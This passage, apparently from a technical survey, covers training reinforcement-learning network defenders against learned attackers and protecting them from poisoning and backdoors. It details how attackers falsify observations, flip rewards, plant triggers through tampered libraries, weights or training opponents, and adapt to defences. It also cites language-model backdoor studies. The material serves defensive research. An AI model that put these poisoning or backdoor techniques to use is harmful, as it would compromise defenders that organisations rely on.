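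Blue's best choice against the scripted red is A. Red's best response to A is the learned attack, and blue loses 119 points. Blue then switches to B and loses only 40. The script does more damage against B than the learned attack does, so red returns to the script, and blue returns to A. Each switch helps the side that makes it, but after four switches both sides are back where they started.

Neural networks make this worse, because learning to beat the current opponent can overwrite what the network learned about earlier ones. Blue then has to relearn policy A.

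*Training both sides at once* takes less compute per step, but Dartmouth calls the approach notoriously unstable in complex environments in its description of one such project, *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation* (Xie, Koh and colleagues, 2025). The project trained blue and red together in CybORG. One shared network estimates the value of every pair of blue and red actions. The program uses these values to build a small payoff table for the current situation, calculates the balanced choice for each side, and trains each policy to imitate its side's choice. Because the shared network sees both players' actions during training, a change in the opponent's behaviour disturbs it less. Training produces one policy per side, and the only way to find out how well the blue policy resists attack is to train a new red agent against it.

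### A pool of opponents

Keeping old policies instead of overwriting them breaks the cycle. The *double oracle* method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, does this systematically. An oracle is any procedure that returns a best response to a given opponent. In network defence, the oracle is a run of reinforcement learning.

1. Start with one frozen blue policy and one frozen red policy.
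2. Play every blue policy against every red policy, and put blue's average returns in a table.
3. Solve the table. The solution is a mixture for each side, meaning a set of probabilities for choosing among its policies, such that neither side gains by changing its own mixture alone.
4. Train a new blue policy against red's mixture and a new red policy against blue's mixture.
5. If the new policies improve on the mixtures by no more than a small margin ε in total, stop. Otherwise add both to the table and return to step 2.

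The pair of mixtures in step 3 is a Nash equilibrium of the table. In the two-by-two example, let blue choose A with probability p. Blue's expected return is −25p − 60(1 − p) against the script and −119p − 40(1 − p) against the learned attacker. Raising p helps against the script and hurts against the learned attacker, so the worse of the two returns is highest where they are equal:

$$-25p - 60(1-p) = -119p - 40(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \tfrac{20}{114} \approx 0.18$$

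Both returns are then about −53.9. Blue cannot guarantee as much with a single policy, because its return could fall to −119 with A or −60 with B. Red's best mixture uses the script 69% of the time and the learned attack 31%.

To use the mixture, blue draws a policy at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. The guarantee covers the average over many intrusions, so blue will still lose about 119 points whenever it has drawn A and the intruder uses the learned attack. The guarantee also assumes that red does not know which policy blue drew. Red might find out by exploiting an unimportant workstation and watching how blue reacts, and then switch to the attack that suits that policy. Neither red agent in the table does this, so the figure of −53.9 does not include the effect of such probing.

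### How a new red agent reopens the game

Suppose step 4 produces a third red agent, which does exactly that kind of probing. Its scores are also invented: blue returns −70 against it with policy A and −100 with policy B. Against blue's mixture of A and B the average is

$$0.175 \times (-70) + 0.825 \times (-100) \approx -94.7$$

The old guarantee was −53.9, so blue's mixture loses another 40.9 points when red switches to the new agent. This loss is the mixture's exploitability if the new agent is a true best response; otherwise, the exploitability is larger.

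With the new column in the table, blue's best mixture becomes A 55% of the time and B 45%, which guarantees about −83.5. Reweighting recovers 11 of the 41 points, and blue needs a new policy to recover more. One candidate, C, comes from blue's own step 4. Suppose C returns −45 against red's old mixture, 8.9 better than blue was getting.

The stopping rule adds the two sides' gains. With G for blue's return, μ for the current mixtures, and π′ and ν′ for the new blue and red policies, the sum simplifies because the current value cancels:

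$$E = \big[G(\pi', \mu_R) - G(\mu_B, \mu_R)\big] + \big[G(\mu_B, \mu_R) - G(\mu_B, \nu')\big] = G(\pi', \mu_R) - G(\mu_B, \nu')$$

Here E is −45 − (−94.7), or about 50 points. If both new policies are exact best responses, the best return blue could guarantee in the whole game lies between −94.7 and −45. This range should narrow over many rounds, though a single round can widen it.

Computing exact best responses on a network is infeasible, so in practice the method stops when neither side's training finds an improvement. The result is a *resource-bounded* equilibrium, which holds only for opponents with the same learning methods and training time. The margin ε must also exceed the noise in the evaluation. An average over 100 CAGE-2 episodes can have a standard error of one to four points, so a gain of one point may be due to chance.

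### The double oracle on CAGE-2

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, ran this method on CAGE-2. They extended step 4 to train several candidates per side with different learning methods, because no one knows beforehand which will do best. The two blue designs were the PPO agent from Cardiff University that won the original challenge, with its ability to recognise the scripts removed, and a PPO agent that represents the network as a graph.

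Red used PPO with action masking, which blocks invalid moves during training. This shortens the search at which Meijer's red agent initially failed. Red's reward was the negative of blue's, so red gained a point whenever blue restored a machine. That suits a worst-case opponent, though real intruders have other goals.

Training every new policy for 5 million steps took about a day per round. To save time, the researchers started each one from a pretrained "generalist" policy and trained it for 1.5 million steps. They evaluated each pairing over 100 episodes.

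| Blue | Red | Blue's return |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture after about 20 rounds | Red's mixture | −27.30 |
| Same mixture | New red agent, trained from random weights for 5 million steps | −93.05 |
| Reweighted mixture | Red's mixture, with the new agent available | −29.75 |
| Final mixture | Red's final mixture | −29.63 |

Neither side found a significantly better policy between rounds 11 and 20, so the stopping rule would have ended training there. But a red agent that started from random weights then lowered blue's score by another 65.75 points, which showed that blue's mixture had been highly exploitable all along. Starting red from the generalist had saved time but made red weaker. In later comparisons, red agents that started from the generalist scored about 24 to 25 against blue's mixture, while agents trained from scratch for 5 million steps scored about 29.

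Once the new red agent was in the table, reweighting the existing blue policies brought the return back to −29.75, without blue having to learn anything new. The pool still contained a useful response to the attack that ordinary retraining might have overwritten. In the invented example, reweighting recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

The researchers kept searching for better policies, using several settings. The best new blue policy returned −27.8 against red's mixture, and the best new red agent held blue's mixture to −29.5. By the formula above, E is 1.7 points, about the size of the standard errors. Each figure comes from a single training run, so another run might have found stronger policies.

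The study also tested the original published graph-based agent and the final mixture against a red agent trained to beat the original. The original returned −117.82. The attacker took over User2, learned the address of Enterprise1, and repeatedly attacked it with exploits that give full control at once. It held privileged access to Enterprise1 on about 60% of steps, which forced blue to keep using Restore and taking the penalty for it. The mixture returned −21.96, and the attacker rarely got out of the user subnet. Because that attacker was already in the pool, this score is mainly evidence that blue had not forgotten how to defend against it. The later failure of new red agents is better evidence of robustness.

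### Speeding up the search

Each round needs new training runs, and the early moves that decide an episode may earn no reward until much later. Palmer and colleagues added a *shaping reward* to guide the learner:

$$F(s, s') = \tau\,\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big)$$

Φ(s) is an estimate of how good the state s is, and τ sets the strength of the hint. The estimate is a weighted average of the value networks from earlier rounds, with weights from the current mixture. A carelessly chosen bonus can teach the wrong behaviour, as when a robot that earns reward for approaching a goal learns to circle it. This form avoids the problem because the terms cancel when discounted and added over an episode of T steps:

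$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \tau\,\big(\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)\big)$$

The agent's choices do not affect the start of the episode, so if Φ is zero at the end, they do not affect the total bonus, and the best policy stays the same.

Across ten short runs per setting, the graph-based blue agent averaged −29.8 with shaping and −38.3 without it, a significant difference. The red agent averaged 24.7 with shaping and 24.2 without it, which is within the noise. Because shaping helped the defender much more than the attacker, a designer who uses it should check that the attacker has not fallen behind. A faster blue learner and an unchanged red one can produce the same apparent convergence as before.

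The table of pairings also grows. When each side has 20 policies and adds two, step 2 needs 84 new pairings. At 100 episodes of 100 steps per pairing, that is 840,000 simulator steps, still far fewer than training takes. Palmer and colleagues found that for many policies, including most of those based on the Cardiff design, some other policy in the table always did at least as well. Dropping these policies would save time, but one of them could become the right response to a later attack, so the researchers suggest rechecking discarded policies from time to time.

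Training takes most of the compute. If every round trains both blue designs and one red agent for 1.5 million steps each, 20 rounds take 90 million steps, compared with 4 million for Meijer's blue agent. Newer work such as *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) focuses on this compute requirement.

### CAGE-4 and other simulators

Palmer and colleagues repeated the experiment on CAGE-4, with five cooperating blue agents. The original defenders had a return of −448 against a red team that had trained against them for 5 million steps. One round of training improved this to −369 for the best new blue team, while the best new red team lowered the original defenders' return to −492. The value of the game then barely changed, from −409 after the first round to −412 at the end, and red agents trained for 5 million steps could not match red's existing mixture.

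Most of blue's gain came from the new agents blocking traffic to the most valuable zones much more often than the original agents, which rarely did. The original team's weight in the mixture dropped to zero after one round.

Training may have converged early because red learned only with PPO. Trident had done nearly seven times as much damage to another graph-based CAGE-4 defender as a PPO red agent had, so training against only PPO attackers does not show that a defender can withstand attackers like Trident. A natural next experiment would be to add such an attacker as an extra red oracle, since the method already accepts several learners per side.

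*AI vs. AI*, an earlier summary by Miles of the same line of work at BAE Systems, reports exploitability directly. On CAGE-2, it fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which Miles presents as a 132% reduction. A true best response cannot produce a negative value, because red could always keep its current mixture and do no worse. The negative value means the newly trained red agent did 12.5 points less damage than the old ones. Miles rightly reports that red could not win, but the cause may have been red's training as much as blue's strength. On PrimAITE, another network simulator, a genetic algorithm (which breeds and mutates candidate attackers) replaced PPO for red, and exploitability fell from 0.019 to 0.004.

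Miles also describes an easy way to get varied attackers. The offensive security team at BT, the British telecoms company, expressed different attacker strategies, such as reaching a target quickly, as reward functions, and red agents learned from these in BT's own simulator. Several learned attackers with different goals would make a broader starting pool than one trained only to lower blue's score.

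*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) applies the double oracle to a simulated network based on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against American infrastructure. Each player may act on many machines at once, so the number of possible actions is very large. The paper's method, DOAR, scores moves on one machine at a time, keeps the best few, samples one per machine and combines the results. It looks only for a response better than the current one, and may miss attacks that bring a reward only when two machines are compromised together.

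In a version where red had one exploit that blue did not know about, the learned defender scored −32 against the learned attacker. A random defender scored −73, no defence −108, and a fixed routine of weekly scans and monthly resets −1,500. These baselines are easy to beat, and the fixed routine did far worse than no defence. The reported spread of the learned defender's scores is almost zero, even though machines join and leave the simulated network at random, so the scores may come from very similar episodes. The comparison supports the method as a way to find sensible strategies, but it does not show how much a stronger attacker could do.

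CyGym's game is also not zero-sum, because the defender gains from completed work that the attacker has no interest in. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender at least the value of the game against any opponent. Other games lack that guarantee, so an attacker whose aims differ from the modelled ones could do more harm. The payoffs also affect the defence in ways a network owner might not expect. When Lanier and Vorobeychik raised the value of uninterrupted work, the equilibrium defender scanned less often.

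### Red agents too weak to teach anything

Every procedure in this section fails if the red agent is weak, and the scores do not reveal the failure. Blue wins, red finds no improvement, and the stopping rule is met as if training had succeeded. Palmer and colleagues' own run nearly ended this way at round 20, and they conclude that even the best training framework will struggle to produce a robust defender if the red agents are weak.

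Besides the trial against a passive defender described earlier, several checks can expose a weak red agent:

- Train some red agents from random weights, with a longer budget than the routine rounds use, before accepting that the game has converged.
- Use more than one kind of learner for red, and add the scripts as well.
- Keep one red learner out of training altogether and use it only for the final test.

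The rule for ending the rounds must be chosen just as carefully when no policy is being trained. In *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model attacker looked for flaws in a web application while a language-model defender repaired the code. Neither model learned between rounds, so only the software became harder to attack. The rounds ended when neither side produced new findings, a repair run failed, or the number of vulnerabilities stayed the same for three rounds, with a limit of five rounds. By the fifth round, 90% of the defences succeeded.

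A constant number of vulnerabilities could mean that the software was safe or that the attacker could no longer come up with new attacks, an ambiguity that Palmer and colleagues also faced. Huang and colleagues did guard against another false success, in which a repair stops the attack by breaking the service. They counted those cases separately and found none in their adversarial loop, compared with up to 60% when the agents cooperated. A blue agent on a network could achieve the same kind of false success by isolating every machine that red might target, so a designer should track service to legitimate users during training and in the final test.

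Strong red agents are scarce partly because simulators such as CybORG need modifications before blue can train against a red agent that learns. Palmer and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that an attacker trained in a sufficiently realistic simulator could be useful to criminals. They argue that the field should confront this risk openly, because defenders trained against poor opponents have weaknesses.

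## Protecting training from poisoning and backdoors

The methods in the previous two sections assume that the training program correctly records what happens in each episode. That is reasonable in a simulator on the designer's own computer, but less reasonable for a defender that continues learning after installation, which a company might want because its machines, software and users keep changing. Such a defender learns from the logs of a live network, and an intruder who controls part of that network can write some of those logs.

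### How a false reading becomes a false lesson

A DQN agent stores its experience as records, each holding a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Training moves the estimated value of taking a in s towards a target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose blue isolates a compromised node, earns 0.5, and reaches a state s′ in which its best action is worth 0.8. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1.22. If an intruder falsifies two readings in the stored s′, the network's estimate of its value may drop to 0.1, and the target falls to 0.59. If blue also estimates that doing nothing is worth 0.9, it will learn to leave the node alone, even though isolating it worked and the recorded reward was correct.

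A single falsified record has little effect, but the agent trains on its stored records many times. Some agents also use prioritised replay, which draws records with large errors more often. Falsified records tend to produce large errors, so prioritised replay can give them extra weight.

### Poisoning a defender of 32 nodes

Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, ran what appear to be the first poisoning experiments on a network defender. They emulated a software-defined network of 32 nodes and 48 links, in which one central program controls how traffic moves. Blue sees 80 bits, one for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server, or do nothing. Red starts with three captured nodes and spreads along the links by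 fixed rules. A detection system reports 90% of compromises to blue and raises no false alarms of its own.

Without poisoning, a double DQN agent (DDQN, a version of DQN that corrects its tendency to overestimate values) kept 21 nodes safe and connected to the critical server, and an A3C agent kept 20.

One attack flipped the sign of the reward in up to 5% of the DDQN agent's records, targeting those where a flip would most increase the agent's training error. The agent learned more slowly, sometimes much more slowly, but still found the best actions.

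This is partly what one would expect if the flips were random, because the average reward for each action would shrink to 0.95r − 0.05r = 0.9r, leaving the ranking of actions unchanged. An attacker who chooses which rewards to flip can do more damage. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) describes an attack on a wireless-network controller that inverts or shrinks the reward whenever the agent is doing well, so the agent learns that its good actions are harmful. The 2018 result is therefore reassuring only about attackers who can alter few rewards.

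The other attack falsified readings. At each step, the attacker reported one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy. To choose the nodes, it tried each one in turn and kept the changes that most reduced the value of blue's preferred next action. The number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent.

The comparison between the two attacks is unequal, because the reward attack touched at most 5% of the records and the reading attack could touch all of them. The researchers did test smaller versions of the reading attack:

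- When the attacker could falsify only four particular nodes, two in each direction, blue still saved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without an attack.
- When the attacker could not read blue's network and prepared the false readings on a substitute agent, the attack was only slightly weaker. This held even when the substitute used the other learning algorithm.
- When the attacker falsified only the first three steps of each episode, the attack was weaker but still worked. The DDQN agent's whole response consists of isolating four nodes, so three steps may cover most of its important decisions.

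An attacker who knew the best sequence of actions in advance and tried to prevent it did more damage, especially to the DDQN agent, than one who pushed the defender towards a particular wrong action. A poisoner can therefore succeed by making the right response look bad, without planning what the defender should do instead.

### A larger network and a partial view

In 2019, Han and colleagues repeated the reading attack on the partly hidden 100-node network described in the section on threat models. They also emulated this network. They first compared four kinds of tampering: flipping rewards, falsifying readings at random, choosing false readings that lower blue's reward, and choosing false readings that make the best action less likely. The last did the most damage. Random false readings did little damage, which suggests that ordinary sensor faults are much less dangerous to training than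 errors chosen by an attacker.

The researchers attribute the greater damage under the larger view (51 nodes instead of 34) to a substitute that resembles the real defender more closely. However, the attacker in this study can spread only along links it knows, so a larger view also gives it more routes. Even without poisoning, the best defence saved 92 nodes against the attacker with the smaller view and 82 against the one with the larger view, so some of the extra damage may come from the harder defence problem.

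One result shows why a limit on false readings per step is a poor measure of danger. With six nodes available for false alarms, an attacker that raised one false alarm and hid one compromise per step did more harm than one that did two of each. The slower attacker took longer to use up the six nodes, so it poisoned more steps of each episode.

Both studies assume that the red agent can forge alarms on machines it does not control, which is doubtful on a real network for the reasons given in the section on threat models.

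### Raising rewards to compensate

The 2018 study also proposed a simple countermeasure. Whenever a reward is positive and blue did not choose the action at random, the training program replaces r with

$$r' = \min(1,\; 1.05\,r)$$

The reasoning is that when poisoning begins, blue's chosen action is probably still the right one, and a positive reward confirms that it is fairly good. The attacker is trying to make blue abandon that action, so a small bonus should help blue keep it.

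The bonus is small compared with the damage. In the earlier example, it raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.525 and the poisoned target from 0.59 to 0.615, which recovers about 4% of the loss. It also isn't aimed at poisoned records. If every reward rose by 5%, every return would too, and the ranking of actions would stay the same.

The adjustment therefore works only through its exceptions, one of which is that random actions get no bonus. This reinforces the actions blue's policy already favours, so it should help if the poisoning starts after blue has learned a good policy and hurt if it starts before. The cap also has the side effect of nearly erasing the difference between some high rewards. For example, 0.98 and 0.95 become 1 and 0.9975.

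Han and colleagues tested the adjustment on the DDQN agent against one attack, in which the attacker had full knowledge of blue's network and could falsify four nodes. The adjustment made training much less vulnerable. Without an attack, blue still learned the best actions, sometimes after a delay. They described the results as preliminary, and in 2019 they reported that the method did not work well on the 100-node network.

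### Undoing the false readings

Their replacement, *inversion*, tries to reverse the attacker's changes before blue learns from them. For each stored record, the training program does the following:

1. It finds a′, the action that blue's network values most in the next state as reported.
2. It flips each node's reading in turn and calculates the value of a′ after each flip.
3. Among the nodes reported as compromised, it picks the one whose flip gives the highest value, as a suspected false alarm. Among the nodes reported as healthy, it picks a suspected hidden compromise in the same way.
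4. It applies both flips and stores the corrected record, either alone or next to the original.

If the designer expects more false readings per step, step 3 picks several nodes of each kind.

For example, suppose five nodes are connected in a row, with red entering at node 1 and the critical server at node 5. Red holds nodes 1 and 2, and blue's best response is to isolate node 3. Red hides its presence on node 2 and raises a false alarm on node 4, so the record shows nodes 1 and 4 as compromised. For that false state, blue's network still gives isolating node 3 the highest value, but that value is only 0.40. The values in the table are invented.

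| Node | Reported as | Value of isolating node 3 if this reading is flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compromised | 0.30 |
| 2 | Healthy | 0.60 |
| 3 | Healthy | 0.45 |
| 4 | Compromised | 0.55 |
| 5 (server) | Healthy | −0.90 |

Of the two nodes reported as compromised, flipping node 4 gives the higher value for isolating node 3, and of the three reported as healthy, flipping node 2 gives the highest. Flipping both restores the true state because red chose these two false reports to make isolating node 3 look as bad as possible, so undoing them makes it look as good as possible.

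Suppose the false alarm is more convincing and blue values isolating node 4 at 0.50. That action becomes a′, and the search tries to find readings that make it look good. Clearing node 1 could do this, because node 4 would then be the only reported problem. Marking node 3 as compromised could also do it, because isolating node 4 would then cut red off from the server. With both changes, the "corrected" record would show red on nodes 3 and 4 when it is really on 1 and 2, so four readings would be wrong instead of two.

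Inversion therefore needs value estimates that are already roughly right, but blue learns those estimates from the same poisoned records. Inversion is also likely to work better against subtle falsifications than against ones that change blue's decisions.

Han and colleagues tested inversion against the strongest attack in their study, which combined the larger view with two false alarms and two hidden compromises per step. Without the defence, blue lost the critical server in almost 100% of runs. With it, the average was below 30%, whether the designer had assumed one, two or three false readings of each kind. This is a large improvement, but a defender that loses the critical server that often is still not fit for use.

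The procedure changes readings even when nobody has tampered with them. In runs without an attack, blue still usually learned the best actions, and where the DDQN agent did worse, it saved one node fewer. The larger drawback is that training slowed significantly, because every record needs a pass over all 100 nodes. The researchers suggest checking only the nodes whose false readings do the most harm.

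On CAGE-2, the threat model could narrow the search further. Red can change only the two access bits of each machine, which leaves 26 bits to check instead of 52. Red also benefits mostly from hiding its compromises, so the search could look only for hidden compromises. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### An attacker who knows the defence

In 2018, Han and colleagues reviewed defences for image classifiers and found that most had assumed an attacker who was unaware of them. Researchers later defeated many of these defences by attacking them directly, including ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Han and colleagues planned to test their own adjustment against an informed attacker in future work. The 2019 tests of inversion used the same attack as before, without adapting it to the defence.

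An informed attacker would choose its false readings δ by their effect after the correction:

$$\min_{\delta}\; Q\big(s' + \delta + \delta'(\delta),\, a^*\big)$$

Here δ′(δ) is the correction that inversion would make, and a* is the right action. The search takes little computation. Under the limits of the 2019 study, with eight nodes available for false alarms and two for hidden compromises, there are 28 ways to use two of each. Each needs one pass of inversion over 100 nodes, so the attacker needs about 2,800 evaluations of a substitute network per step. A designer who wants to rely on inversion should run this search first. The five-node example suggests that it would find lies strong enough to change a′, after which the defence makes the record worse.

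Inversion also assumes that the readings are false. If red misleads blue through legal actions, as Meijer's trained attacker did, every reading is true and "correcting" it introduces errors.

### Backdoors in bought and outsourced agents

Poisoning that ruins a defender shows up in its scores, but a backdoor leaves the ordinary scores intact. If x is an ordinary observation and f(x) the same observation with the trigger added, the attacker wants a policy that satisfies

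$$\pi_{\text{bd}}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_{\text{clean}}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi_{\text{bd}}(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid f(x))$$

A backdoor attack usually inserts a trigger into a small share of training steps and rewards the agent for the unwanted action when the trigger appears. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDOOR*, made this easier by adjusting the reward automatically during training, and planted backdoors of 53 designs across 11 tasks. They found that defences borrowed from other kinds of deep learning did not work. Their attacker can change what the agent observes and edit its stored records, which is close to the access an intruder would have on a network whose defender retrains on its own logs.

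Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, consider a user who receives a trained agent from a larger organisation, where a malicious employee has tampered with the training environment and rewards. The user has the agent's network and a clean copy of the environment, but knows nothing about the trigger and lacks the resources to retrain the agent.

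They focus on *in-distribution* triggers, which look like something the environment could normally produce but almost never occur by chance. *Backdoors in DRL* (2025) likewise treats these as the more serious threat. On a network, the three scans in a set order described in the first section would be one example. An observation filter has nothing abnormal to remove, and red can produce the trigger without access to blue's sensors.

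A tester could look for short triggers by brute force. CAGE-2 has thirteen machines, so there are 13³ = 2,197 ordered sequences of three scans. Testing each one in 100 episodes of 100 steps takes about 22 million simulator steps, which is feasible. There are 4.8 million sequences of six scans, and testing them the same way would take 48 billion steps. The trigger could also depend on the type of exploit or on timing, so a search that finds nothing rules out very little. Training a red agent to find the trigger is no easier, because it gets no reward for the first two scans of a three-scan sequence.

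### Detecting a trigger from the agent's neurons

Vyas and colleagues first showed that cleaning the observations can fail. In the Atari game Breakout, they tested a published method that removes anything outside the range of patterns seen in clean play. The method removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. When the trigger was instead a missing tile in the wall, which looks like normal play, the method left it in place and the backdoor still worked. The method also took several days to run, longer than training the agent.

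To look inside the agent, they then switched to a small grid world in which an agent has to cross a river of lava. They used PPO to train one clean agent and one with a backdoor, for 60 million frames. The trigger, a cross of lava squares, made the backdoored agent walk into the lava. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger, so an ordinary test could not reveal which one had the backdoor.

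The detector works in three steps:

1. Record how strongly the policy network's neurons respond in 10,000 clean episodes.
2. For each neuron, set a normal range from the 2nd to the 98th percentile of these responses.
3. In use, count the neurons outside their range, and raise an alarm if the count passes a threshold.

The best version caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of those without it. The researchers chose it from 720 combinations, nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each, by using triggered episodes, which a real user would not have. But the method doesn't depend entirely on finding the best combination, because most of the nine sets separated the two kinds of episode well at any reasonable threshold.

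False alarms would be a bigger problem in a company. If one episode in a thousand contains a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.92 \times 0.001}{0.92 \times 0.001 + 0.03 \times 0.999} \approx 3\%$$

Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person when the detector raises an alarm. For a defender that runs 30 episodes a day, false alarms would cause about one unnecessary handover a day, which an operations team might accept. The detector would also need testing against new intruders, because an unfamiliar attack without a trigger could push neurons outside their normal range just as a trigger does.

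### Detecting a trigger from the agent's choices

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, watch the action probabilities instead of the neurons. For each of the K actions, they take its average probability μ and standard deviation σ from clean play. They then measure how many standard deviations the agent's current probability p lies from that average, and halve the sum of the squares to get the drift d:

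$$z_k = \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad d = \tfrac12\,\big(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\big)$$

A tiny constant added to each σ prevents division by zero. If the drift stays above its usual 95th percentile for five steps in a row, then with probability one half the program replaces the agent's action with the one most common at that point in clean play. This requires no information about the trigger, and the agent does not have to be retrained.

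They compared this with two earlier methods, BIRD and SHINE, which try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the agent. The table gives average game scores for the first two rows and win rates for the last two, over 1,000 rounds. The last four columns show results with the trigger present.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | No defence | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
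| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| Run to Goal (two opponents) | 49.9% | 18.8% | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |
| Cooperative team (QMIX) | 99.1% | 21.9% | 95.1% | 98.6% | 96.9% |

SHINE did better on three of these four tasks. BehaviorGuard did better when the trigger was a sequence of moves by an opponent, as in Run to Goal, the task most like facing a red agent on a network. BehaviorGuard was also faster on single-agent games, taking 35 minutes in total, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD and 6.75 hours for SHINE.

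The replacement action depends only on the step number, not on the state. This may do little harm in a video game with a regular rhythm, but it would cause trouble on a network. For example, blue might restore User3 at step 7 because it usually does so then, even though red is on Enterprise1.

The drift score also reacts to unfamiliar situations that poisoning did not cause. With CAGE-2's 145 actions, the score averages at most about 72 in clean play. Suppose blue gives Restore on one server a probability of 5% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If an unfamiliar intruder raises this to 80%, that action alone adds ½ × 15² ≈ 112 to the score, and the program may overrule blue when it is responding correctly.

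Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs recalibration when opponents change, and they leave for future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

Two other methods also work while the agent runs. *PolicyGuard* (2026) flags suspicious steps without access to the agent's parameters, so it would suit a buyer whose vendor keeps them secret. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses a planning algorithm to search for action sequences that make the agent fail, then plans around them.

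Nobody seems to have tested any of these detectors on a network defender. Vyas's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists network defence among its limitations and future work because its experiments used only grid worlds and Atari games. A first test on CAGE-2 would take fairly little work. Researchers could plant a known three-scan backdoor in their own PPO defender, run the detectors on it, and count the alarms that a newly trained red agent sets off without the trigger.

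### Tampered tools and training partners

Retraining an agent from scratch does not remove a backdoor if the training tools are its source. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in the rollout buffer, the library component that holds recent experience during training. Every agent trained with that library inherits the backdoor, whatever the agent's design or starting point. Their other attack alters the weights of a finished agent and needs no training data, so an attacker could download a clean model and upload a changed copy under a similar name. Across six Atari games, both attacks did about as well as attacks that control the whole training process. The weight-altering attack also evaded the defenses BIRD and SHINE.

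The thesis adds a backdoor that appears only after installation. The attack changes the weights of a cleanly trained agent using Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory flips bits nearby.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that an outside training opponent can also plant a backdoor, using only legal moves. The opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it makes a particular sequence of moves, the trigger, and if the learner responds the way the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The learner collects the reward and comes to associate that response with success. With triggers in only 3% of the training data, the backdoor worked over 90% of the time and cut the learner's returns by 80%.

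This matters when blue trains against many red agents, as the previous section advises, because some of those agents may come from other organisations. A tampered red agent on CAGE-2 could scan three machines, wait for blue to choose Sleep, and then stop attacking. Blue would avoid the usual penalties and learn that Sleep is a good response to those scans. A designer can check outside red agents for episodes in which they suddenly stop attacking, and can use those agents only for testing.

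Work on language models suggests that ordinary further training is unlikely to remove a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that such training can even strengthen one. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that models given backdoors through extra training did better on ordinary tasks than models without that training, so a buyer who checks only performance would tend to pick the compromised model. Language models are very different from a PPO agent with 52 input bits, so these results point to a possible risk but don't predict what would happen in such an agent.

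Attackers currently have the advantage. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that reached nearly 100% success on 12 Atari games without hurting normal play. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes defence as inherently more complex and resource-intensive than attack.

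### Safeguards that need no new algorithm

Since no detector has a record on network defenders, an owner has to rely mainly on controlling what reaches the agent.

The owner should know the source of the learning library, the simulator, the training opponents and the final weights. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, shows whether the installed weights are the ones the vendor released. Repeating the check on the copy in memory would also catch altered bits. A hash can't detect that the vendor's own training was compromised, so a buyer with the resources should train the agent in-house, using libraries whose code someone has reviewed.

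The owner also needs clean data that cannot be altered from the live network. Before replacing the old defender with a retrained one, the owner should run both through the same simulated episodes, against scripted and trained red agents, and compare what they do on each machine. In the first section's example, an intruder deleted the penalties for losing Enterprise1. If red rarely goes there, the average return might fall only slightly, but comparing responses by machine would show that the new agent had stopped defending that server. This test would miss a backdoor, because the clean episodes do not contain the trigger.

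Checking training records against fixed rules takes little compute. A CAGE-2 reward can never be above zero, so a program can reject any record with a positive reward. An intruder can then at most erase a penalty. If three of twenty records of a server's loss show 0 instead of −1, the average only moves from −1 to −0.85, so hiding the loss means editing nearly all of them.

However, a cap on the poisoned share of the whole data set gives little protection to records of rare events. If a month's 10,000 records include 50 about break-ins at Enterprise1, red can falsify all 50 by changing only 0.5% of the data. The owner should therefore check records of rare and important events separately, and compare them with evidence from network equipment that red cannot rewrite.

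Finally, the owner can limit learning on the live network. The safest choice is to freeze the agent and retrain it offline at intervals, using only episodes someone has investigated. The owner can also limit how much each update changes the policy, for instance by capping the shift in action probabilities on a fixed set of test observations at 0.05 in total variation distance.

An attacker could stay under that limit every month and still move the policy by as much as 0.6 over twelve updates. Han and colleagues cite an earlier "boiling frog" attack of this type on a system for detecting unusual network traffic. Each new version should therefore be close to an approved original as well as to last month's version, and the owner should keep that original ready to reinstall.

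## What real networks add to the difficulty

The CAGE-2 defenders in the previous sections guard thirteen machines that never change, against attackers with a fixed list of moves. A company has more machines, replaces them often, and has to keep its network serving users while the defender works. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning.

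### More machines

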